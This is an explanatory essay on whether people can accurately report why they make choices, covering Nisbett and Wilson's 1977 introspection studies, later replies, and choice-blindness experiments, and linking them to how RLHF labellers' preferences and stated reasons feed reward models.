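# How reliably people can report the reasons for their choices, and what this means for AI systems that learn from human feedback

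## What a learning system takes from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it is now a usual stage in turning a language model into a chatbot. People choose between outputs, score them, comment on them and sometimes explain their choices. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can explain their choices. This matters for RLHF because sincere but wrong explanations look the same as correct ones in a dataset.

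In a typical task, a labeller, meaning a person who judges an AI system's outputs to produce training data, reads a user's request for a letter telling a landlord that the user is moving out early, followed by two replies. Reply A opens with a sympathetic line and gives a short draft. Reply B gives a longer draft and a paragraph on notice periods. The labeller marks A as slightly better and, when asked for a reason, types that A is clearer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected more than 40,000 comparisons of roughly this form in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their labellers either rated the replies on a six-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", or declared both invalid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words.

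Nobody could tell from the record alone whether she chose A because she found it clearer, or whether the sympathetic first line won her over and clarity was just what came to mind when she reached the box.

### Four kinds of question

To choose between two replies, a labeller only has to read both and react to them. She doesn't need to know why she prefers one, just as a person doesn't need a theory of taste to prefer one soup to another. Her choice produces a preference label, a record that a labeller judged one of two outputs to be better.

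Some projects also ask for ratings on named criteria. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had labellers score each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between the two. These questions are about the reply, not the labeller's reasons for her choice. To rate the correctness of the paragraph on notice periods, she needs to know some tenancy law. She also has to judge each criterion separately from how much she likes the reply overall, and she may fail to do so without noticing. Each criterion must mean the same thing to every labeller, too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.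 Ratings can't simply replace choices either, because two replies can both earn a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable.

Asking for a reason is trickier, because "why is A better?" has two readings. The labeller may take it as a question about the replies and give a justification, such as that A is clearer because its draft is five lines long and puts the moving date first. Anyone can check that against the text, and it can be a good justification even if it played no part in her choice. She may instead take it as a question about what caused her to pick A, which requires knowledge of her own mental causes. Her answer is then an introspective report, which is what a person says about the causes or steps of their own choice, as distinct from the choice itself. Psychologists call a sincere explanation that does not match the real cause a confabulation. Instructions to "justify your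 choice" leave both readings open, and "A is clearer" could be an answer to either.

A labeller may state how much each attribute counted in her choice, for example that clarity counted about twice as much as completeness. These stated weights can only be read as introspective reports. They are harder to give than a reason because she has to judge the size of each influence as well as name it. An analyst who has a long run of her choices can also estimate the weights statistically, without asking her anything. Comparing these fitted weights with the stated ones is one way to test self-knowledge.

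One dataset holds something close to all four kinds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants scored up to four opening replies on a slider, and the model with the top score continued the conversation, so the scores worked as a choice. Afterwards participants rated how well that model had performed on attributes such as fluency and factuality, and how important each attribute had been to their choice, with items such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". They also wrote free comments on what was good, bad or missing. An earlier survey had asked the same people how important these attributes are in a chatbot generally. A person can truthfully answer in the survey that factual accuracy matters most and then pick a reply for its charm, but she can answer the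 "because" items accurately only if she knows that charm was her reason.

### From labels to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the system that acts is called the agent, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions to represent how much somebody wants them, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total high. A programmer can often write the reward function for a video game, since the game keeps score. It is hard to think of a suitable function for a robot helping in a home, an example Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) raise in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is also hard to write one for an engaging story, because no program can verify the story's pace or plot.

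*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, so that no one has to write the reward function by hand. The method treats their preferences as if they came from a hidden reward function, with a person preferring whichever clip has the higher total reward. It then infers that function from the comparisons.

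OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3, set the pattern for chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Labellers write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several replies to each prompt in a second set of 33,000, and labellers rank them. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, its estimate of the reward.
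3. The language model, now in the role of agent, answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score high.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually add a penalty in the third step for drifting too far from the model they started with. In production, they repeat the steps with fresh labels. No human judges replies during the third step, so the reward model applies whatever it has learned from the labellers, good or bad, to tens of thousands of replies that none of them has read. InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, and not to human values at large.

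Between the labels and the reward model stands a formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. If reply A has reward rA and reply B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the exponential is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. With a gap of 2, the exponential is about 0.135 and the probability is 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scale is also relative in that the preferred reply may itself be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

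Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is logistic regression on reward differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents it. If labellers prefer replies like A to replies like B in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is 1. Each label shifts the gap towards the reply it favours, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model had given that label. At a gap of 2, another label for A has a strength of 0.12, while a label for B has a strength of 0.88. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether they reflect a labeller's insight or a mistake.

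By the same arithmetic, random errors shrink the fitted gap between replies, while shared biases become part of the reward. Suppose the true gap is 2, and tired labellers toss a coin on one comparison in five. A then wins about 80% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.4. A still ranks higher, and more labels will make that ranking more certain. Now suppose that labellers slightly favour any reply with a sympathetic opening, without noticing and without much caring about sympathy when they think about it. More labels do not remove this bias, and the third step produces a chatbot that uses more sympathetic openings. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the Bradley–Terry model a local approximation and lists ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the labeller's expertise and disagreement about values as other influences on real labels.

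Much of what labellers supply never reaches the reward model. Lambert describes how projects often collect the strength of a preference and then reduce it to "A over B". Wang and colleagues tried keeping the strength in their 2024 dataset by multiplying each label's contribution to the training loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that one "much better" counted as much as three "slightly better" labels. Disagreement between labellers is lost too. For their 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues had three to five people label each pair and kept the three closest judgements. They dropped the pair if those three were still far apart, and otherwise averaged them.

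The standard pipeline does not use the labeller's stated reason, "A is clearer". The reward model trains on the prompt, the two replies and the label, and the label would be the same if she had written that A was funnier. She can therefore be completely wrong about her reasons without doing any harm at this stage. Her reasons begin to matter when developers also train on them or read them to decide what to fix. Free comments can be enough to learn a reward model from. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that importance labels, which mark the parts of an output that mattered, are not enough on their own, because importance is always relative to some judgement and the system needs that judgement too.

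Lambert says in the September 2026 version of the book that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not publicly known. The book describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

### Three ways for feedback to go wrong

People often run together three faults in human feedback, though the faults have different causes and spoil different data.

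A labeller may be unable to say what moved her to prefer one reply over another. This makes her introspective reports less reliable, including the weights she says she gave to different criteria and any reason she offers as a cause of her choice. The label still correctly records that she preferred reply A, but neither it nor the Bradley–Terry formula shows whether she would stand by that preference if she knew what lay behind it. Justifications are more reliable than causal reports because a reader can check them against the reply. Ratings on a named criterion are also mostly unaffected, although a labeller's general liking for a reply can influence the score.

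A labeller may also have had no preference until asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms in response to a question, so it depends on how the question is asked. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no view and replies because the form requires it. When a preference is constructed, the label depends in part on the order of the replies or the wording of the instructions. Ratings shift in the same way, and reasons and weights describe a preference that might not have existed under another wording. It is not obvious what a labelling project should do about this. The 2024 NVIDIA team removed the option of calling a tie so that labellers would stop avoiding a choice and look harder at small differences. That may well bring out faint but real preferences, but it also forces a labeller with no preference to produce one.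 Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a constructed preference still carries some information about what the labeller cares about, and that the problem is smallest where one reply is plainly better than the other.

The remaining fault concerns the agent. A labeller may have a settled preference and still misunderstand how the system learns, what it did or what it can do. Suppose she believes that the chatbot looked up the rules on notice periods, when it produced the paragraph from its training alone. She may then rate B higher for research that never took place. Or she may prefer A but pick B because she thinks the system needs a lesson about legal detail, and the formula treats her choice as a statement that B is the better reply. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish feedback that a person gives in order to teach from behaviour that reveals what the person wants. An algorithm designed for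 one will interpret the other incorrectly.

Ratings are more likely than comparisons to depend on an unstated baseline. In a comparison, the labeller judges each reply against another she can see. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a score for a single reply generally depends on the agent's current policy as an unstated baseline. A labeller who gives a reply 4 out of 5 because it improves on the agent's usual replies may give the same reply a 3 a month later, once the agent has got better. The baseline also affects the reasons she reports and how much weight she says each one had. If she takes the system's accuracy for granted, she might say that accuracy hardly counted.

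A rater's ignorance of the agent is less of a problem than a false belief that she acts on. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* was meant to work with raters who did not understand the algorithm, and a rater doesn't need to understand it to report which clip she likes better. But the clips generally began from different situations, so raters still had to decide whether to credit the agent for what it did or for where it started.

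Any of these faults can occur without the others, so a simple check that finds one may miss the rest. A labeller who makes up her preference on the spot may report quite accurately how she did it, since she has only just thought it through. Another may have preferred short letters for twenty years and be wrong about why. Asking a labeller the same question twice, in different words or a different order, is a good way to detect a constructed preference, because the answer tends to change. It is much less likely to reveal the other two faults, since a person can give the same mistaken reason every time, or act every time on the same mistaken picture of the agent.

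## The 1977 claim that people infer their reasons, and the replies to it

The idea that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, and wrong in the same way each time, owes much of its standing in psychology to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people explaining a choice usually work out what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, rather than looking inward, and then report that cause as if they had observed it. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies.

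Some cognitive psychologists had already proposed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. George Miller gave the example of a person recalling their mother's maiden name. The name arrives at once, and they can't say how they found it. Nisbett and Wilson saw three problems with this view. First, its evidence came from perception and memory, and nobody had shown that it held for choices and judgements. Second, it didn't allow for people ever being right about their own thinking, though it seemed unlikely that they were always wrong. Third, people can usually answer easily when someone asks why they took a job or why they like a friend, and the view didn't explain where those answers come from if people can't observe their own thinking.

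### Reasons as guesses about causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices using general theories about what causes what. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are unspoken assumptions from their culture, or patterns they believe they have noticed in their own past. When none of these helps, people may pick a cause that is merely similar in meaning to the effect. Suppose a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he reached this answer by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, and he used private knowledge only to check quickly that nobody he strongly disliked had been there.

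Under this theory, people can still be right about their reasons. They should be right when the true cause is easy to notice and remember, when it is a plausible cause of what they did, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. If a stranger hits a man and walks off, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, but a bystander could explain it equally well and by the same means. Correct explanations and confabulations therefore come from the same process, and differ in whether the person's assumption about causes fits the case. Nisbett and Wilson also expected the two to feel alike. They predicted that people would be most confident when the candidate causes were few, salient and plausible, whether or not those candidates had any effect.

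They also predicted where people would go wrong. People would miss the influence of the options' order or position, because it seems absurd that a nightgown's place in a row could affect its quality. They would overlook things that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that nobody made, as well as posture and tone of voice, for which they have few words. They would look for large causes of large effects, as when insomniacs in one study blamed stress or neurosis and overlooked an overheated room. Their reports would become less accurate after a delay, since a person who has forgotten the actual influence can report only the stereotype.

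### The experiments

Part of the evidence came from a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which people received electric shocks of rising strength. Some first took a dummy pill that the experimenter said would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute those symptoms only to the shocks. In interviews afterwards, only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical participant recalled building radios as a boy and supposed that he had got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically said that many people probably did react that way, but that they had not. These interviews are weak evidence, because Nisbett and Wilson took them from unpublished data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the limits of introspection* checked the 1966 article and found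 no mention of them.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is better evidence. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the swinging cord had helped them. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

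Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small experiments on everyday judgements. They used little deception and made sure that participants had noticed both the stimulus and their own response. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words, among them "ocean–moon", and later answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. The experimenters expected "ocean–moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across the eight such pairs, the average frequency of the target answers doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the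 pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, while for another, 2.44 times as many students reported one as the pair had probably influenced.

The best-known experiment came about by accident, after a failed attempt to test whether the smell of clothes affects people's opinion of them. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked passers-by in shops which of several garments was of the best quality, and why. One group of 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and another 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured whatever lay furthest to the right. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they doubted the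 interviewer's sanity. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had this effect, but suggested that shoppers habitually look round before committing themselves, and so hold back from choosing what they see first.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly and intolerantly, while his looks, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most who saw the warm version found these three features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this effect of a general impression on judgements of particular qualities a halo effect. Both groups denied that how much they liked the teacher had affected their ratings of the features. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them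 like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of those features.

People also reported influences where there were none. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The experimenters cut a passage about the baby's messy crib, a passage describing the baby, both, or neither. The cuts changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. If they were right, the average should have been higher with the passage, even if the passage reduced the impact for some of the other readers.

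Another 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the corridor and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% said the same of the poor focus, a result Nisbett and Wilson call their one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. In a further study, 75 men predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. An assurance of "no permanent damage" made no difference to their predictions, although most said it had.

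In *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, Wilson and Nisbett (1978) concluded from four such experiments that people's reports about what influenced them may be of little use as a guide to what actually did.

### Outsiders who make the same mistakes

Errors alone would not show that people infer their reasons, because people might observe their reasons inaccurately. Comparing participants with outsiders gives better evidence, because a participant who can observe what influenced her should know something that a person who has only read a description of the experiment does not. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders in several studies predicted the same influences that participants reported, including ones that did not exist. For example, readers who had never seen the crib passage predicted almost exactly the effect that the others wrongly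 reported.

The fullest comparison is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each of the five factors had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, only answered questions of the form "suppose you knew that someone was quite attractive; how would that affect your liking?"

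Nisbett and Wilson report the results as correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers reported accurately what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but observers' guesses were accurate too, correlating 0.98 with the true effects. People in the culture generally know that good credentials suggest intelligence. On the other three judgements, readers and observers were wrong in much the same way. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so the differences between −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 mean little, but the gap between those figures and the 0.94 for intelligence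 is harder to dismiss.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge. A person's report shows that she is aware of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation. They applied the test to earlier studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had stated how much weight they gave to different indicators. The stated weights agreed to some extent with weights fitted to the experts' judgements, but the experts might just have been repeating what they had learned in training. A researcher could find out by asking for the weights before the experts saw any cases, or by asking a stockbroker what weights another stockbroker would use.

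When both groups are right, their agreement shows that private access is not needed to explain the participants' answers, but it does not show that they had none. A woman who really did notice that the credentials impressed her would give the same answer as an observer who guessed it. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source, because two groups are unlikely to reach the same wrong answers from different sources. That source need not be a theory about minds, however. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants what answer the experimenter expects. They also considered the comparison with observers confounded. A question about whether a power saw spoiled the film encourages a yes both from somebody who heard the saw and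 from somebody who is only imagining it.

### Concessions, and the trouble with "process"

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses, including that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They say this selection largely failed, because most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did. By their own account, they predicted the effects no more accurately than their participants reported them. This is some defence against the charge that they rigged the results, but the studies still don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Measuring that would require a representative sample of everyday choices, including the many where the cause is obvious.

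Nisbett and Wilson also granted that a participant who denied the influence of position may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, and that people who named some other cause may often have been right that it mattered more. In the word-pair experiment, for example, if the memorised pairs raised the target answers from 10% to 20% on average, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may well have been one of them. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never be accurate. They said that to show this, an experimenter would have to interrupt people mid-thought, tell them to watch their own thinking, and coach them in how to do it.

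In the first major reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that nobody could refute the theory as it stood, partly because it did not define the "processes" that people supposedly could not observe. MacCoun (1983) explains the circularity in *In Search of Introspection*, a master's thesis reviewing the dispute. If every accurate report counts as a report of mental "content", and every inaccurate one as a failure to observe "process", no result could contradict the claim.

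Nisbett and Wilson count as content what people are attending to, what they feel, what they plan and how they evaluate things, all of which they say people know, and also the intermediate results of thinking, which they say people often know. When an acquaintance told them that he had found his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, they replied that this was only an intermediate result, which left open how he had come to think of the surname. But the same reply could be made to any step a person reports. Suppose a labeller remembers reading the paragraph on notice periods, finding it tedious, and then turning to the shorter letter. By this standard she has reported only content, not process, although most people would say that she had explained her choice.

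In 1980, Nisbett and Lee Ross asked a clearer question, whether a person is aware that a particular response depends on a particular stimulus. MacCoun quotes this version with approval. It avoids the word "process" and can be tested, but it makes another objection more prominent, which is that each participant in the 1977 experiments saw only one version of the situation. A student who watched the cold teacher never saw the warm one, and even the experimenters could find the halo effect only by comparing the two groups. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm summed up the inference that critics disliked, in which psychologists conclude that people do not understand their own behaviour from their failure to identify the variable that the experimenter manipulated.

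Nisbett and Ross answered that "life itself has a between design". Students meet one warm Belgian instructor or one cold one, never two who are physically identical and differ only in warmth. Nisbett and Ross were right that these experiments resemble ordinary conditions. But if people give the wrong reasons because they have nothing to compare, then they lack evidence about causes, and an outside scientist with the same single observation would lack it too. Their mistakes would not show that they lack access to some part of their own thinking.

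Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged the reports of each group before comparing them with the average effects, and averaging can conceal self-knowledge. For example, the spilled coffee might make half of the readers like the applicant more, because it seems human, and the other half like her less. If all the readers reported their own reactions correctly, the average report and the average effect would both be zero, and neither would show how accurate the individual reports were. Smith and Miller compared individuals instead. As MacCoun describes the result, readers who said that a factor had influenced them tended to give ratings above the average for that factor. The correlations were small but statistically significant.

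Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence of access to mental processes, which seems too strong. When asked whether the credentials influenced her, a reader who rated the applicant highly can infer from her rating that they probably did, even if she noticed no influence at the time. The reanalysis still shows that readers knew something about themselves that group averages had hidden. Later experimenters showed each participant many combinations of the factors to measure what influenced each person separately. In some of these studies, people described themselves more accurately than observers did.

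### Thinking aloud and answering afterwards

Another reply came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), who needed verbal reports because they studied problem solving by having people talk while they worked. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, they argued that psychologists were grouping very different kinds of report together as introspection. To show which kinds can be trusted, they described how a thought becomes available for a person to report.

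1. Sights and sounds stay for a moment in sensory memory, where the mind matches them against patterns in long-term memory. Recognising a face may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds. The result reaches awareness, but the steps that led to it leave no trace to report.
2. Whatever the person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. She can put these into words directly.
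3. New items soon push the old ones out. Some of the old ones pass into long-term memory, but forming a lasting new memory takes about 8 to 10 seconds of processing for each item.
4. If somebody asks about the thought later, she has to retrieve it from long-term memory. She may fail, or retrieve something similar from another occasion, or fill the gap by working out what she must have thought.

Arithmetic shows the difference the first two steps make. An adult who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer, so she can report the two numbers and the 7 but nothing in between. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she has to hold on to intermediate results such as 315 (7 times 45), and she can mention them as she goes. Practice moves tasks from the second kind to the first, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

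Ericsson and Simon call a report concurrent if the person gives it while she is still attending to the thought, and retrospective if she gives it afterwards. Concurrent reports are more complete, provided that she only says what is already in her mind. Speaking should change nothing if her thoughts are already in words, but it slows her down if she has to put images into words. In one experiment they review, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer.

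Asking people to give reasons, however, makes them look for information that they would not otherwise have attended to. People who were asked to state a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, solved it in fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In a study of clinical psychologists, those who had to talk through and explain their judgements the second time were less consistent with their own earlier judgements than those who worked silently. This suggests that explaining changed how much weight they gave to each piece of information. People asked for reasons during a task can therefore accurately describe a decision that they would have made differently in silence.

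Reports that people give during a task can be very consistent with what they do. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed otherwise. William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort picture cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or nearly correct rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could report. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell later showed that guessing explains the gap. With two piles, a person who doesn't know the answer is right half the time. If people knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the other 56.4%, they would guess correctly on 28.2% of trials and be right on 71.8% in total. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but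 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon could then explain most of the 1977 failures without denying that people can report their thoughts. Many of the questions were easy to answer without consulting memory. A man who is told that he took more shock than average, and is asked why, may reasonably think the experimenter wants a theory. Often so much time had passed that participants would have needed effort to retrieve the relevant thought, and nobody told them to try. Some questions concerned information that had never been in memory. Readers of the Updike scene could not remember how it would have affected them without the crib passage, because they had not had that experience.

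They also found a neglected detail in Maier's results. People who said the pendulum solution had come to them in a single step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. This fits the idea that a thought which leads straight to an action may be forgotten before the person can report it. It does less to explain why people who had seen the useless hint credited it. Those people filled the gap in their memory with the more plausible story, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

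The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon point out that the "content" Nisbett and Wilson say people can access is much the same as what short-term memory holds in Ericsson and Simon's model. Both sides agree that people who don't remember a thought will often invent an explanation. They disagree about how much this should worry researchers. Ericsson and Simon think researchers can avoid the problem by asking sooner and by asking for thoughts instead of explanations.

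That advice has most support for puzzles, sums and sorting tasks, where people hold the intermediate steps in mind because they need them. Liking one thing more than another may be closer to recognising a face. Ericsson and Simon admit that the studies in the 1977 review contain little information on what participants had attended to, and they call for new experiments to find out. MacCoun ran one in which participants judged 32 people from lists of their traits. A third thought aloud, a third were told to attend carefully, and a third had no special instructions. Some reported what had influenced them immediately afterwards, and others a week later. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. One thesis with a null result can't settle the matter, but it gives no sign that thinking aloud makes people's reports about their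 judgements of others more accurate, as it does for multiplication.

### Can position be a cause without being a reason?

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article published for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, argues that sceptics are wrong to treat the stocking experiment as evidence that introspection fails. According to the article, introspection concerns the process of deciding, but sceptics have tested it on the causes of that process. The article also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision and with remembering it afterwards.

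A shopper can report her reason correctly even if position affected her choice. She moves along a table of identical stockings, feels each pair, finds the last slightly finer, and picks it. Position may have made the last pair feel finer, or made her slow to commit to the first. "It felt finer" would then be a true account of how she decided. She would also be right to say that position wasn't her reason, since hardly anyone thinks stockings are better for being on the right. She would be wrong only about the stockings and about what made them feel different.

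This answers anyone who cites the experiment as proof that people cannot tell how they decide. It is a weaker reply to Nisbett and Wilson themselves, who already accepted that people know their sensations and evaluations. They denied that people can observe the effect of a stimulus on a response, and their interviewers asked the shoppers about such an effect. Almost all the shoppers said that position had no effect, which cannot have been true of all of them. Nobody can tell which shoppers were wrong, because some of those who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it wherever it lay.

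The favourable reading also depends on whether the last pair felt finer to the shopper before she chose it, which the experiment did not record. She may have just stopped at that pair and thought of fineness only when the interviewer asked for a reason. In that case "it felt finer" is a confabulation, even if introspection isn't supposed to detect causes. Asking shoppers to think aloud as they handled the stockings could help to distinguish the two possibilities.

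The distinction helps little with the false positives. A description of a filthy crib could well be a reader's reason for finding a scene upsetting, and readers said it had moved them even though removing it made no difference. *Telling Just What We Know* allows the reply that these readers were reasoning about causes rather than introspecting. That may be correct, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that people often reason about causes without realising it when they explain themselves.

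A person may therefore be reliable about the steps of her choice but unreliable about its causes, and how much that matters depends on what the listener wants to know. "It felt finer" is enough for a shop assistant who wants to find her another pair of stockings. Someone who wants to predict what she will choose after the table is rearranged needs to know the cause. So does a developer who trains a reward model on her choices, because position will affect the labels whether or not it was her reason.

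A commentator on Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describes the stocking comparison as introspection under "degraded conditions", because the chooser had no reason in mind to discover. A fair test would need people who do have a reason, and an experimenter who knows what it is. The commentator doubts this would be easy to arrange, and says it is much easier to set up an experiment in which the person has to be wrong.

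## People who defend choices they did not make, 2005 to 2025

Most of the experiments from the 1970s could show that a group of people had misjudged its reasons, but not which members were wrong. In 2005 a team at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. The team let people choose between two options, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. A reason that fits only the rejected option cannot have been the reason for the choice. Most people did not report the swap, and they often explained the replacement as if they had chosen it. The team named this choice blindness.

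### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces. A trial with a swap went as follows:

1. The experimenter showed the participant two cards with a face on each. Behind each card he had hidden a second one with the other face.
2. The participant pointed to the face she found more attractive.
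3. The experimenter laid the cards face down and slid a hidden card across to her, covering the card she had pointed to with his sleeve.
4. About two seconds after the faces had gone out of sight, she picked up the card, which now showed the face she had rejected. He asked her why she had chosen it.

Each person judged 15 pairs, with swaps on the 7th, 10th and 14th. The experimenter also asked for reasons on three pairs that he had not swapped. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and the rest took as long as they liked.

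The team counted a swap as immediately noticed if the participant gave any sign of noticing, even a remark that something had gone wrong with her choice. After the last pair, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and then explained the trick. They let anyone who then said she had noticed something look through the cards and pick out the swapped ones. The team counted her correct picks even if she also picked cards that had not been swapped.

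Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including the swaps they later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but did no better when the faces were clearly different than when they were similar. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick.

People's reasons for the swapped faces sounded much like their reasons for faces they had chosen. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found no difference between the two sets in emotion, detail or certainty. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the similarity was not due to everyone being too uninterested to say much. People were also no more likely to laugh or to be unable to give a reason after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

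Some of the reasons were clearly false. If a participant picks a blonde woman and then says she liked the dark hair, she must be describing the card in her hand. Other reasons fitted only the original face. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Some reasons, such as a nice face, could apply to either. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues compared 391 new reports from a group of 80 people, using word counts and a statistical method that maps how words are used together. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed a contrast, but again found very few differences.

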